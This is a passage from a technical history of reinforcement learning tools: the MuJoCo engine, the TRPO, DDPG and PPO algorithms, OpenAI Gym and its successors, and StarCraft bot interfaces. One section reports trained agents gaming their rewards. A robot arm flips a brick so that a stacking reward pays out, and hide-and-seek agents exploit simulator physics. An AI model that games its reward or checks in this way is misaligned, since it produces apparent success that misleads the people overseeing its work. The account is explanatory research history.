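Existing engines fell into two families, which Erez, Tassa and Todorov later compared in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*. Robotics programs such as SD/FAST described a body by its joint angles and computed its motion quickly and accurately, but SD/FAST did not handle contact, so several research groups had written their own contact code around it. Game engines such as Bullet, Havok, ODE and PhysX handled contact, but they tracked every rigid part separately, with six numbers for position and orientation, and then applied corrections to hold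 the joints together. A flat chain of five hinged links therefore required 30 numbers instead of five angles, and numerical errors could pull the joints apart. Havok and PhysX also left out Coriolis forces, which affect rotating bodies, because a game only has to look plausible.

Erez and colleagues also describe how much work it could take to make a simulation usable. In DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, research teams controlled a humanoid robot simulated with ODE. An experienced, well-funded team prepared the simulation, yet it was only "borderline usable" for at least six months of the nine-month programme, and grasping remained a problem for longer.

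The Washington group published its own engine, MuJoCo, in 2012, about three years after starting. Naddaf's first Atari interface took less time, but he started with a finished emulator. Building MuJoCo included research into the physics of contact, and the University of Washington's *Modeling and Simulation of Multi-Joint Dynamics with Contact* lists papers on that subject up to 2014. Erez, Tassa and Todorov call themselves MuJoCo's developers. Nash's 2016 podcast page, *physics based optimization for robot control*, credits only Todorov, who had by then founded Roboti LLC to distribute the engine. Neither account shows which of the three wrote which parts of the code.

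### How MuJoCo computes a footstep

MuJoCo describes a body by its joint angles, as SD/FAST did, and adds a new treatment of contact. Todorov set out the method in *Convex and analytically-invertible dynamics with contacts and constraints* (2014). Leaving out a term for closed loops and other fixed connections, the equation of motion is

M (v′ − v) = h (u + p − c) + Jᵀ f

Here v is the list of current joint velocities, and v′ is the list one timestep later. The *timestep* h is the simulated time that each update covers. M is the inertia matrix, which describes the body's resistance to acceleration at each joint and how one joint's motion affects the others. The term u is the control forces from the motors, p is passive forces such as those from springs, and c combines gravity with the Coriolis and centripetal forces. The term f is the contact impulses (force multiplied by time). J converts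 joint velocities into velocities at the points of contact, and its transpose Jᵀ converts impulses at those points into effects on the joints. For one hinge that touches nothing, the equation reduces to Newton's second law for rotation.

The engine can compute everything on the right side of the equation except f, because how hard the ground pushes back depends on how the body is moving. One older method treats the ground as a very stiff spring, but needs timesteps of around a microsecond to be accurate. Game engines instead require that, at each contact, either the impulse is zero or the surfaces stop approaching each other. With friction and many simultaneous contacts, solving this exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

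MuJoCo relaxes the strict rule and chooses the f that minimises

½ fᵀ (A + R) f + fᵀ (v⁻ − v\*)

subject to two conditions. The ground can push but not pull, and the sideways friction impulse cannot exceed the friction coefficient μ times the upward impulse. The vector v⁻ holds the velocities that the contact points would have without any impulse, and v\* holds the velocities the engine aims for. A measures how much an impulse changes those velocities, and R is a small positive quantity that softens the contact. The problem is *convex*: the expression is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so an optimisation routine cannot settle in a wrong one.

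Suppose a 1-kilogram foot, with no leg attached, touches the ground while moving down at 0.5 metres per second. Over a timestep of 10 milliseconds, gravity adds about 0.1 metres per second to its downward speed, so v⁻ is −0.6. A is one divided by the mass, which is 1. With v\* set to 0, the expression becomes ½ (1 + R) f² − 0.6 f, which is lowest at f = 0.6 / (1 + R). If R is almost zero, the impulse is 0.6 newton-seconds and the foot stops. If R is 0.1, the impulse is about 0.55, and the foot sinks about half a millimetre into the ground during the timestep. If the foot were moving upwards, the lowest point would be at a negative f, which the first condition rules out, so the impulse would be zero.

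If the foot also slides forward at 0.8 metres per second, with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and R almost zero, a textbook calculation keeps the upward impulse at 0.6 and allows a friction impulse of 0.3. MuJoCo's minimum is at an upward impulse of 0.8 and a friction impulse of 0.4, because a larger upward impulse permits more friction and the two together remove more of the foot's energy. The foot therefore leaves the ground at 0.2 metres per second when it should have stayed down. Todorov concedes in his book that balls on a slipping platform "jump a bit" in MuJoCo, and he accepts this as a drawback of a smooth, convex model.

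That smoothness helps with planning, because a planner has to know how a small change in a force would alter the movement, and with strictly rigid contacts the movement can change abruptly. The softness also lets the engine work backwards from a movement to the forces behind it. When someone pushes against a perfectly rigid wall, nothing moves, so the force can't be calculated from the motion. A soft surface gives way slightly, and the force can be calculated from how far it moves. The learning methods that made MuJoCo famous use neither feature and only need the engine to compute the next state quickly.

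### Speed, and the tests against other engines

In *MuJoCo* (2012), Todorov, Erez and Tassa reported about 400,000 evaluations per second on a 12-core machine for a humanoid with 18 degrees of freedom and six active contacts. If each evaluation covers 10 milliseconds of simulated time, this is 4,000 times real time, the speed they calculated that planning would need. The complete planner still ran seven times slower than real time on a standard PC when making a simulated humanoid get up from the floor. *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo* (2025) describes real-time planning with the engine on physical robots, including a four-legged robot that walks on its hind legs.

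The 2012 paper also compared MuJoCo with SD/FAST on a single core. These tests covered the inertia matrix and the forces in c but not contacts, which SD/FAST cannot simulate.

| Model | Degrees of freedom | SD/FAST, evaluations per second | MuJoCo, evaluations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated bodies | 34 | 122,000 | 151,000 |
| Chain | 31 | 128,000 | 103,000 |
| Hand | 32 | 89,000 | 101,000 |
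| Humanoid | 29 | 130,000 | 123,000 |

The developers had hoped only to come close to SD/FAST, which generates special code for each body, so they were pleased with a tie.

Their later comparison with game engines included a simulated hand gripping an object while the arm swung. They looked for the longest timestep each engine could use without the hand dropping the object. The fourth column below multiplies the first two numbers to give the approximate speed of a successful grasp. The last column is for 27 loose capsules falling on the floor, a typical game scene.

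| Engine | Grasp, updates per second | Longest successful timestep | Speed relative to real time | Capsules, updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 2,900 | 0.03 ms | 0.09 | 4,400 |
| ODE | 6,000 | 0.25 ms | 1.5 | 23,700 |
| PhysX | 3,000 | 2 ms | 6 | 5,200 |
| MuJoCo | 6,500 | 16 ms | 104 | 3,600 |

Most of MuJoCo's advantage in grasping comes from its longer timestep. It was the slowest engine at simulating the unjointed capsules. Erez and colleagues disclosed that they were testing their own product and offered to share the code. They also measured each engine's accuracy by comparing its results with those it produced at a tiny timestep, so an engine that consistently computes the wrong physics can still score well.

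### Trust region policy optimisation

In February 2015, John Schulman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), which reported the first widely known deep reinforcement learning results on MuJoCo.

A weakness of policy gradient methods is that a change of the same size in the network's weights may barely alter the policy at one moment and ruin it at another. A bad update can also spoil the data the policy learns from, which does not happen in supervised learning. A simulated hopper that has unlearned how to stand collects only examples of falling over, so it may not recover.

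Sham Kakade's *natural policy gradient*, from the 2002 proceedings of the NIPS conference, had already addressed part of this. It measures the size of an update by the change in the probabilities of actions:

w ← w + α F⁻¹ g

where g is the ordinary policy gradient and F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the probabilities respond to changes in the weights. The researcher still has to choose α. TRPO replaces it with an explicit limit on the change in the policy. It looks for new weights that maximise

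average of [ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ] A

subject to: average KL(π_old, π_new) ≤ δ

A is the advantage, as in the policy gradient formula. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The limit δ was usually 0.01. If a cart-pole policy pushes left or right with equal probability, this limit lets one update change the probabilities to about 57 and 43 percent. TRPO finds the natural gradient direction, takes the largest step that should satisfy the limit, and shortens it if the new policy breaks the limit or fails to improve.

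Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on three two-dimensional jointed bodies: a swimmer with two motors, a one-legged hopper with three and a two-legged walker with six. Each policy was a small network with one hidden layer of 30 to 50 units. TRPO learned all three movements from scratch. The natural policy gradient managed the easier tasks but did not produce a hop or a walk that moved forward. They also used TRPO to play seven Atari games from screen images.

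In June 2015 the same group published *generalised advantage estimation*, an improved way to compute A. It starts with a network V(s) that predicts future reward. After each step t, the surprise is

d(t) = r(t) + γ V(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))

and the advantage adds up this surprise and later ones, with decreasing weight:

A(t) = d(t) + γλ d(t+1) + (γλ)² d(t+2) + …

The λ works much as it does in TD-Gammon. Setting it to 0 makes the estimate depend on a single prediction, which may be wrong, while setting it to 1 includes the randomness of everything that happens later in the episode. Values slightly below 1 worked best. Combined with TRPO, the method trained a three-dimensional two-legged body to run and another to stand up from the ground.

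The running task used about 50 million steps of 10 milliseconds, or 5.8 days of simulated time. By Todorov's 2014 figures, a single core could simulate a humanoid 100 times faster than real time, so the physics would take about an hour and a half. At real-time speed, each run would have taken nearly six days, which would have been very slow for a researcher who had to try dozens of settings.

### Deep deterministic policy gradient and proximal policy optimisation

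TRPO discards its data after each update. DQN reuses data from earlier steps, but it has to compare the values of all available actions, which it can't do when a joint motor can apply any force within a range. Even with only three force levels per joint, an arm with seven joints has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions.

In September 2015, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues at DeepMind presented *deep deterministic policy gradient*, or DDPG, which gets around this by training a second network to choose the action. The policy network μ(s) outputs one exact set of forces, and the critic Q(s, a) estimates their value. The critic's target is

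y = r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′))

so the policy's choice replaces DQN's search for the best action. The policy network then changes its weights in the direction that raises Q(s, μ(s)). DDPG kept DQN's experience replay and slowly updated target networks. The formula for training a policy of this kind came from a 2014 paper by David Silver and colleagues.

DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks with the same settings, generally within 2.5 million steps, a twentieth of what DQN used for an Atari game. Lillicrap and colleagues scored it on a scale where 0 was the performance of random actions and 1 was that of a planner with full access to the physics. The learned policy scored above 1 on some tasks. The planner used a version of the planning method for which the Washington group had written MuJoCo, and two of the engine's developers, Erez and Tassa, co-wrote the DDPG paper.

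Schulman, by then at OpenAI, returned with colleagues in July 2017 with *proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO. It aims for the stability of TRPO with much simpler code. Write ρ for the ratio of new to old probability in the TRPO formula. PPO maximises

average of min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where *clip* holds ρ within the given range and ε is usually 0.2. If an action turned out well, raising its probability improves the objective only until ρ reaches 1.2. If it turned out badly, lowering its probability stops helping at 0.8. There is then little incentive to move far from the old policy, and the program can make several passes over the same data with ordinary gradient steps.

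Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on the same seven MuJoCo tasks, running each version three times per task for a million steps. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and a version that penalised the KL divergence averaged 0.74. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very bad result on one task.

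### Bodies, rewards and falling over

MuJoCo only simulates the physics, so each environment also needs an interface, rules for reward and for ending an episode, and a file describing the body. Several of the bodies are older than the deep learning results. The commonly used humanoid descends from the one in the 2012 planning paper by Tassa, Erez and Todorov. Rémi Coulom trained a neural network to control a simulated swimmer in his 2002 doctoral thesis.

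In 2016, Yan Duan and colleagues at Berkeley collected 31 tasks in a benchmark and released it with rllab, their software for running the experiments. Their hopper earns, at each step,

forward speed − 0.005 × (sum of squared actions) + 1

and the episode ends if the body drops below a height of 0.7 or leans more than about 11 degrees. The middle term discourages violent movements. The extra 1 is a bonus for staying up. Without it, an agent might do best by throwing itself forward and crashing. With it, a dive at 2 metres per second that lasts 20 steps earns about 60, while standing still for 500 steps earns 500. Standing still is therefore a tempting way to get a decent score, and the agent has to find out that hopping pays more.

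TRPO and DDPG were among the best algorithms that Duan and colleagues tested on basic and locomotion tasks. Every algorithm failed at the benchmark's harder tasks, in which a body had to collect food or find its way through a maze as well as move.

In *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), Tassa, Doron, Erez and colleagues aimed for tasks with a standard structure and interpretable rewards. The reward for each step lies between 0 and 1 and an episode usually lasts 1,000 steps, so a perfect score is close to 1,000 on every task. The running cheetah's reward, for example, is a tenth of its speed in metres per second, capped at 1. Falling does not end the episode, so a walker that falls has to learn to get up. Scores from the suite and from rllab are therefore not comparable, although both run on MuJoCo. DeepMind's staff built the surrounding software for their own research, according to *dm_control*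 (2020).

### A flipped brick and a runaway ramp

Reward rules often contain mistakes that designers notice only after training. In 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind used a variant of DDPG to train a simulated robot arm in MuJoCo to stack one Lego brick on another. One version of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, which they assumed the arm could raise only by lifting the brick. The agent learned to turn the brick upside down, which also raised the underside and was much easier than stacking.

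The physics can have gaps too. Todorov warned that optimisation methods "automatically search for loopholes in the physics", and DeepMind traces this observation to Karl Sims, an artist and researcher who evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s. MuJoCo closed some gaps in game engines but had others. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a MuJoCo world with movable boxes and ramps. Some hiders exploited the contact physics to force ramps out of the play area so the seekers could not use them. Seekers found they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Such moves earn reward in the simulator but would be useless on a real robot.

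### How much depended on the engine

The order of events fits the idea that the lack of a good simulator had held back learned control. The natural policy gradient dates from 2002, MuJoCo from 2012 and TRPO from 2015. Aravind Rajeswaran, Kendall Lowrey, Todorov and Kakade added further support in a 2017 paper. They used the natural policy gradient to train linear policies, which have no hidden layers, and reached scores comparable to those of neural networks on the standard MuJoCo tasks, so these tasks did not require deep policies.

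But they also used generalised advantage estimation and normalised the step size much as TRPO does, so their method was not purely the 2002 one. The PPO comparison shows how badly a poorly controlled update can perform in the same environment. Coulom trained a neural network to control a simulated swimmer without MuJoCo, but he had to do much of the simulation work himself. MuJoCo's clearest contribution was to make such experiments easy to repeat and to let different groups work on the same bodies.

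Rajeswaran and colleagues also found that the usual tasks produced fragile behaviour. Because each episode began in nearly the same position, agents learned a narrow path of movement and could not recover from a push. Changing the environment so that episodes began in more varied positions made the policies more robust.

### The licence

Tassa, Erez and Todorov wrote in 2012 that MuJoCo would be free for academic research. Roboti later sold licences for it, and the sample program in Todorov's book has to load a key file before it can simulate anything. Students could get a free licence and others a short trial. TechTalks' *What MuJoCo’s acquisition means for DeepMind’s AI & robotics research* quotes a Cardiff University paper that put the price for institutions at $3,000 a year or more, often too much for small research teams.

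The fee became a wider problem after OpenAI included MuJoCo tasks in Gym, its free collection of environments. Many users complained, and in 2017 OpenAI released Roboschool, a free substitute built on Bullet. Its developers adapted familiar bodies and added new tasks, so scores from the two engines were not directly comparable. The PPO paper used Roboschool rather than MuJoCo for its most elaborate demonstration, in which a three-dimensional humanoid ran towards a moving target and got up after being knocked down. Bullet's developers had been adding joint coordinates by 2015, so Roboschool's engine differed somewhat from the version that had performed poorly in the grasping test.

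Large laboratories could easily afford a licence, and according to TechTalks, computing usually cost them far more. OpenAI's project to train a robotic hand, for example, used a cluster of about 30,000 processor cores. A small university group working on the hopper or the walker needed much less computing, so the licence could be a large part of its budget. The group could either pay or use a free engine and give up direct comparison with most published results.

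DeepMind (2021) announced on 18 October that it had bought MuJoCo and made it free to use. At first it distributed only a compiled library, which people could run but not modify. Crowe (2022), in *DeepMind’s open-source version of MuJoCo available on GitHub*, reported the release of the full source code in May 2022, and versions for graphics processors followed. At the time of the source release, TRPO was seven years old and PPO nearly five. Researchers had produced the main results despite the licence, which for most of that period restricted who could check them on the original tasks.

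## OpenAI Gym, Universe and a common interface

By early 2016, researchers could train agents on Atari games through ALE and on simulated bodies through MuJoCo, but the two had different software interfaces, so anyone who wanted to try one algorithm on both had to write separate code to connect it to each. In April 2016, OpenAI, a San Francisco research laboratory then four months old, released Gym, a free Python library that gave both the same interface.

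### The reset and step calls

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes how a learning program controls a Gym environment through two calls. The `reset` call starts an episode and returns the first observation. The `step` call carries out an action and returns the new observation, the reward, a true-or-false flag named `done` that marks the end of the episode, and diagnostic information.

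Each environment also declares an *observation space* and an *action space*, which describe what the observations look like and which actions are valid. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Gym's successor, lists the types of space. A `Discrete` space is a numbered list of choices, such as cart-pole's two pushes, and a `Box` space contains arrays of numbers, such as the forces for the hopper's three motors.

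The short program below runs the same agent on both tasks. The agent ignores what it observes and acts at random.

```python
import gym

for name in ["CartPole-v0", "Hopper-v1"]:
    env = gym.make(name)
    observation = env.reset()
    done, total = False, 0
    while not done:
        action = env.action_space.sample()
        observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
        total = total + reward
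    print(name, total)
```

The loop contains nothing specific to carts or legs. A learning agent would replace the random choice with its policy, and it could read the two spaces at the start to set the size of its network. Even with a common loop, not every algorithm suits every task. DQN, for example, can't control the hopper's continuous forces.

RL-Glue had offered a common interface years earlier, but it specified the agent program as well as the environment. Brockman and colleagues standardised only the environment so that researchers could write algorithms that learn after every step or ones that collect a batch of episodes first.

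Each task's name ends in a version number that goes up when the task's behaviour changes, so readers can tell which results are comparable. For example, CartPole-v0 stops an episode after 200 steps and CartPole-v1 after 500, so a score of 200 is perfect in v0 but mediocre in v1.

Gym's website had a public scoreboard for each task. Organizers of supervised learning contests can hide the test answers, but Gym's users trained and tested on the same public tasks, so a high score might only reflect careful tuning. Whiteson and colleagues had described this weakness in 2009. OpenAI therefore asked users to submit a written description of their method with a link to the code, so that others could judge for themselves. Brockman and colleagues also wanted researchers to report how quickly an agent learned, because a group with enough computing power can often raise the final score by training for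 longer.

### What Gym built and what it wrapped

Most of Gym's more demanding tasks ran on simulators from elsewhere.

| Tasks in Gym | Existing software behind them |
|---|---|
| Atari games | The Stella emulator and ALE |
| Two- and three-dimensional robots | MuJoCo, with a few tasks adapted from rllab |
| Go on 9×9 and 19×19 boards | Pachi, an open-source Go program, as the opponent |
| Doom, added after the launch | ViZDoom, an interface to the 1990s shooting game |

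OpenAI supplied the common interface, version rules, recording tools and website, along with small tasks from the research literature and some exercises in arithmetic and copying. These additions did not make the Atari emulator or the physics engine faster.

The full DQN paper and TRPO both appeared in February 2015, 14 months before Gym, so any effect Gym had must have been on later research. Brockman and colleagues cite both papers as recent progress they hoped to build on. John Schulman co-wrote the TRPO and Gym papers.

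Connecting 10 algorithms separately to 50 environments would take 500 pieces of code, while connecting each algorithm and environment once to a common interface would take 60. The neuroscience project *Closing the loop between neural network simulators and the OpenAI Gym* (2017) was meant for studying learning in simulated networks of biological neurons, a field without standard tasks. With one connection to Gym, it could use Gym's whole collection of tasks. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) used a ready-made version of PPO on 19 of Gym's MuJoCo tasks and added new tasks written for the same interface.

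Other developers adopted the interface widely. *PyFlyt* (2023), a paper on drone simulation, counts hundreds of environment libraries built on Gym's interface, even though rival interfaces existed. *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) credits Gym with letting researchers test algorithms on many environments "without any integration effort". The Farama Foundation (2022), the nonprofit that took over Gym's maintenance, reported that by October 2022 Gym had been installed more than 43 million times and was used by over 32,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Automated systems often reinstall the same software, so Gym has far fewer users than installations. These figures don't measure hours saved, but the number of developers who chose Gym's interface over the alternatives suggests that it saved them work.

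Gym handled only one agent at a time. Its developers listed multi-agent tasks as future work in 2016, and *Unified Distributed Environment* still described the feature as pending six years later. By then, thirteen contributors had spent a year building PettingZoo, a multi-agent counterpart to Gym with about 60 environments. After releasing Gym, OpenAI also put a Gym-style wrapper around Dota 2, and other developers have since proposed similar standards for language-model agents.

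### Universe

Gym's Atari tasks existed because Naddaf had already spent months connecting an emulator to learning programs. OpenAI tried to avoid this work for other software with Universe, released on 5 December 2016. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Universe* (2016), any program could become a Gym environment without access to its code. The program ran on a remote desktop. The agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back key presses and mouse movements through VNC, a system for controlling one computer from another.

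The first release of Universe contained over a thousand environments. Most were small browser games made in Flash. The rest included Atari games and 80 browser tasks, ranging from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated email program. Publishers including EA and Valve had agreed to let OpenAI add commercial games such as Portal. OpenAI wanted to build a single agent that could use its experience in some environments to learn unfamiliar ones quickly.

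This took a lot of engineering. The team sorted through more than 30,000 Flash games to select the first thousand, and wrote software to open each game in a browser and click through its menus. Twenty screens of 1,024 by 768 pixels, refreshed 60 times a second, would produce about 3 gigabytes of data per second, so the team also wrote its own VNC program to handle the images efficiently. Because Flash games store their scores in too many different ways for a program to read them all from memory, OpenAI trained a neural network to read the digits on the screen, but only 100 of the thousand games had a reward at launch. The credits name 31 people, eight of whom worked on training agents, while Gym's paper has seven authors.

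Jack Clark of OpenAI wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter *Import AI* that the time spent on Universe suggested that "AI’s new strategic battleground is about environments and computation, rather than static datasets" (Clark, 2016). He pointed to similar projects at Facebook, DeepMind and Microsoft. But the amount of work that went into Universe shows only how important its builders expected environments to be.

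In the early experiments, an agent learned Pong in an hour and scored +17 out of a possible 21. Humans scored −11 on the same version, which ran at four times the normal speed. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games. In some of the browser tasks, agents struggled to find any reward through reinforcement learning but could solve the tasks by imitating recordings of people.

No landmark result followed the release of Universe. In its April 2018 announcement *Retro Contest*, OpenAI wrote that it had been unable to get good results from Universe because the environments ran asynchronously and only in real time, and because detecting the state of a game from the screen was often unreliable.

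### Real-time play, delay and misread scores

A Universe game could not run faster than it would for a human player. OpenAI usually trained its agents for slither.io, an online snake game, on 32 copies at 5 frames per second, or 160 steps per second in total. At that rate, the 50 million steps of a full DQN run would take three and a half days, compared with nine hours of Atari emulation. More copies would have shortened the training time, but each needed its own remote desktop. OpenAI could run hundreds at once on its own cluster, a scale few university groups could have afforded.

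When a game runs asynchronously, it continues whether or not the agent is ready. An ordinary Gym environment pauses between calls to `step`, so the agent can take as long as it needs to choose an action or update its network. In Universe's documentation, OpenAI warned that the agent could not take "thinking breaks". A game running at 60 frames a second advances two frames during one of DQN's 36-millisecond updates.

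Network delay made this worse. Over the public internet, an observation took about 110 milliseconds to arrive, the agent needed 10 to choose an action, and the action took another 30 to reach the game, for a total of 150 milliseconds, or nine frames. The total was 80 milliseconds over a local network and 40 on a single machine. Q-learning and policy gradients both assume that the reward in a step results from the action in that step or earlier ones. If the reward arrives several steps late, a method that looks only one step ahead credits the wrong key press. The delay also varied, so the program could not correct for it by shifting every reward back a fixed number of steps.

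The third problem affected the reward. Flashing animations, moving backgrounds and unusual fonts made scores hard to read. Suppose the score is 100 and the network reads it as 700 for one frame. The agent then receives 600 points for whatever it was doing, and loses them one frame later.

These reasons all concern the environments, but the learning methods of the time may also have been too weak to produce a major result. OpenAI had written at launch that mastering the whole of Universe would take an agent "far outside the reach of current techniques". OpenAI's next platform removed the three technical problems, so it gives some indication of how much they mattered.

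### Gym Retro

Gym Retro returned to ALE's approach and extended it to newer consoles, such as the Sega Genesis and the Super Nintendo. It runs games in emulators that advance only when the agent acts, and it reads scores from the game's memory. OpenAI began with 30 Sega games and 62 Atari games in April 2018. *Gym Retro* (OpenAI, 2018) describes the full release the following month, which had over 1,000 games. That release included a tool for finding where a game stores its score and for defining rewards and when episodes end.

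OpenAI tested the new platform with a public contest on Sonic the Hedgehog. Contestants could train their agents on the game's existing levels, and OpenAI then tested the agents on new levels made for the contest. Each agent had a million steps, or about 18 hours of play, to practise on each new level. In OpenAI's own tests, PPO scored nearly twice as high when it had first trained on the existing levels. People who had practised for two hours on the existing levels and one hour on each new level still did much better.

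The winning entry scored 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000, and OpenAI reported that all the top results came from tuning or extending existing algorithms. Agents therefore still struggled to transfer what they had learned, even without Universe's delays or misread scores. The contest covered only one game, but its results suggest that these faults were not the only obstacle to Universe's larger goal. OpenAI archived the *Gym Retro* code in May 2026, according to the project's GitHub page.

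### From Gym to Gymnasium

OpenAI put few resources into Gym after its first release, according to the Farama Foundation, and had stopped maintaining it by late 2020. By then the library often failed to install correctly. In early 2021, OpenAI handed control to the volunteers behind PettingZoo, who repaired it and wrote its first full documentation website. They set up the foundation in October 2022 and continued Gym under a new name, Gymnasium. Users of the latest version of Gym could switch by changing one line of code.

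Towers and colleagues added support for running many copies of an environment at once. The best way to run them depends on the simulator. Running each copy of cart-pole as a separate process is slower than running the copies one after another, because communication between the processes takes longer than the physics. Separate processes did speed up Lunar Lander, a more complex task, on a computer with plenty of memory.

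### How the done flag distorted value estimates

The new maintainers also changed what `step` returns, to distinguish two ways an episode can end. *Termination* means that something in the task ended the episode, such as the pole falling over, and *truncation* means that the episode reached a time limit that exists only for convenience. Gym's `done` flag was true in both cases. An entry in the diagnostic information distinguished them, but many programmers did not know about it.

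The difference matters because Q-learning and actor-critic methods estimate future reward. After a fall there is no more reward, so the value of what follows is 0. After a time limit, the agent could have continued, so the program should still count the estimated value of the next state. For a learned value function V, the correct target is

target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(s′)

where *terminated* is 1 after a real ending and 0 otherwise. Many programs put `done` in its place.

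Suppose a cart-pole agent can balance forever and receives a reward of 1 at each step, with a discount factor of 0.99. The true value of a balanced state is then 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the time limit stops the episode after 500 steps, the correct final target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but a program that uses `done` calculates 1 + 0 = 1.

The pole is as steady at the last step as at any other, and the agent's observation doesn't include the time. The network therefore has to fit targets of 1 and of nearly 100 for what looks like the same state. If one step in every 500 has the wrong target, the estimate settles where

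v = 1 + 0.99 × (499/500) × v

which gives a value of about 83.5 instead of 100. With a 200-step limit, the estimate would be about 67, and with a 50-step limit about 34.

The error also grows as the agent improves. An agent that always drops the pole early never reaches the time limit, so its estimates are unaffected. A skilled agent reaches the limit in every episode. Pardo and colleagues found that standard PPO at first often kept pace with a corrected version, but then stopped improving on tasks such as the walker and the humanoid. They attributed this to the growing number of episodes that reached the limit.

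In that comparison, they treated the time limit as part of the task and told the agent how much time was left. A value of 0 at the end is then correct, and the agent can plan for the cutoff. Their hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. For tasks meant to continue indefinitely, they included the value of the next state when an episode reached the time limit, as in the formula above. With this correction, a hopper trained only on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

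Gym's popularity helped spread the mistake. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled time limits correctly. The foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* claim that most implementations of deep reinforcement learning algorithms had the same fault, but give no count. From version 0.26, `step` returns separate `terminated` and `truncated` flags. Gym's maintainers rejected changes that would have let old programs keep running, because those programs would have continued to make the error without warning.

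### Gymnasium's maintainers and funding

The Farama Foundation still maintains Gymnasium. Twelve core members lead the organisation, and more than 800 people have contributed to its projects. By June 2026, its libraries together had about 420 million installations, and about 37,000 code repositories used them, according to counters on the foundation's website. Towers and colleagues' paper on Gymnasium has 16 authors, including researchers from universities and Meta, and appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

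Volunteers did all of the Farama Foundation's work up to October 2022. The foundation now uses donations to pay developers, according to its *Donations* page, which offers benefits such as priority support to companies and individuals who give $50,000 or more. In 2026 it was still asking for money for full-time engineering. It accepts donations through several sites, and on one of them, Liberapay, it had a single donor in June 2026, who gave a dollar a week.

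## StarCraft, from an unofficial interface to AlphaStar

StarCraft is a science-fiction war game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998. Each of two players starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather minerals and gas to pay for buildings, armies and new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. Both players act at the same time, without turns. They see only the parts of the map near their own units. The rest is hidden by the *fog of war*, so they have to send scouts to see what the opponent is doing. Each player also picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different plans.

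With Universe, OpenAI tried to give agents access to commercial games through only the screen and keyboard. StarCraft researchers instead used interfaces that worked inside the game program. In 2009, programmers built one for Brood War, the expanded version of the original game, without Blizzard's help. Blizzard released one for the sequel, StarCraft II, in 2017.

### BWAPI and the bot tournaments

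Commercial strategy games seldom come with a programming interface, so the University of Alberta held its competitions from 2006 to 2009 on ORTS, a free strategy game written for research. The Brood War Application Programming Interface (BWAPI) let researchers move to a game that people actually played. According to Churchill, in *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, its developers reverse-engineered Brood War, working out how the program operates without its source code. BWAPI reads the game's memory to find out what is happening and writes to it to issue orders. By default, it hides units in the fog of war, so a program has to scout as a person would. Grand Text Auto's *Using StarCraft as a Game AI Testbed* (2009) recommended the game as more complex than existing research systems and pointed to the huge number of recorded human games.

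Ben Weber of the University of California, Santa Cruz, organised the first tournament for StarCraft-playing programs, or bots, in 2010. He started every game by hand on two laptops and ran about 60. In the summer of 2011, David Churchill and an undergraduate, Jason Lorenz, spent several months writing software that scheduled games across a network of computers, and that year's tournament had 2,340 games. By 2017 the figure was 41,580.

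The bots did little learning. *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, describes 15 bots active in 2017, all of which relied on hand-written rules. Its table lists five as using machine learning, mostly for a small part of the game. KillAll, for example, used Q-learning only to choose which units to produce. ZZZKBot, which won two of the three main competitions that year, had four simple plans for an early attack. It recorded which plans had beaten each opponent and used those records to choose one in later games.

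After one of the 2017 competitions, Sejong University matched three bots against people. A professional, Byung-Gu Song, beat all three, while a mid-level player lost to all three. Expert players noted that most bots picked a plan at the start and rarely changed it. In one game, a human player used a single cheap unit to lure a bot's army around the map while preparing the final attack.

### Why eight years of access produced no strong learner

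The learning methods were one obstacle. DQN did not exist until 2013, and it chose among at most 18 actions in games that gave frequent rewards. A StarCraft player can give different orders to hundreds of units, and wins or loses only after thousands of decisions. In *StarCraft II* (2017), Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues wrote that they knew of no attempt to learn the full game from beginning to end, and that they thought these features had made it seem daunting.

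The tools also discouraged the use of machine learning. The tournament machines needed Windows, and BWAPI was written for C++ programmers, while deep learning researchers used other software. In *TorchCraft* (November 2016), Synnaeve, Nardelli and colleagues called machine learning research on such games "tedious". Their library, developed largely at Facebook, works on top of BWAPI. It inserts a small server into the running game, and the server sends the learning program a table of every visible unit's position, health, weapons and other properties. The game then waits for the program's commands, which avoids Universe's timing problems. One of the library's two modes makes it easy to run many copies of the game.

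TorchCraft made learning experiments easier, but the 2017 survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* still found only a few uses of deep learning with BWAPI. Early experiments with TorchCraft covered battles rather than whole games. Facebook's own tournament bot, CherryPi, used TorchCraft but chose its moves mostly through rules and simulated battles.

The tournaments also gave entrants little reason to start from scratch. From 2011, the longest-running tournament required entrants to publish their code, partly because writing a bot took so long. More than ten later bots were based on Churchill's UAlbertaBot. Improving a working rule-based bot was a much safer way to win than training a neural network that might never learn to build an army.

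### Blizzard opens StarCraft II

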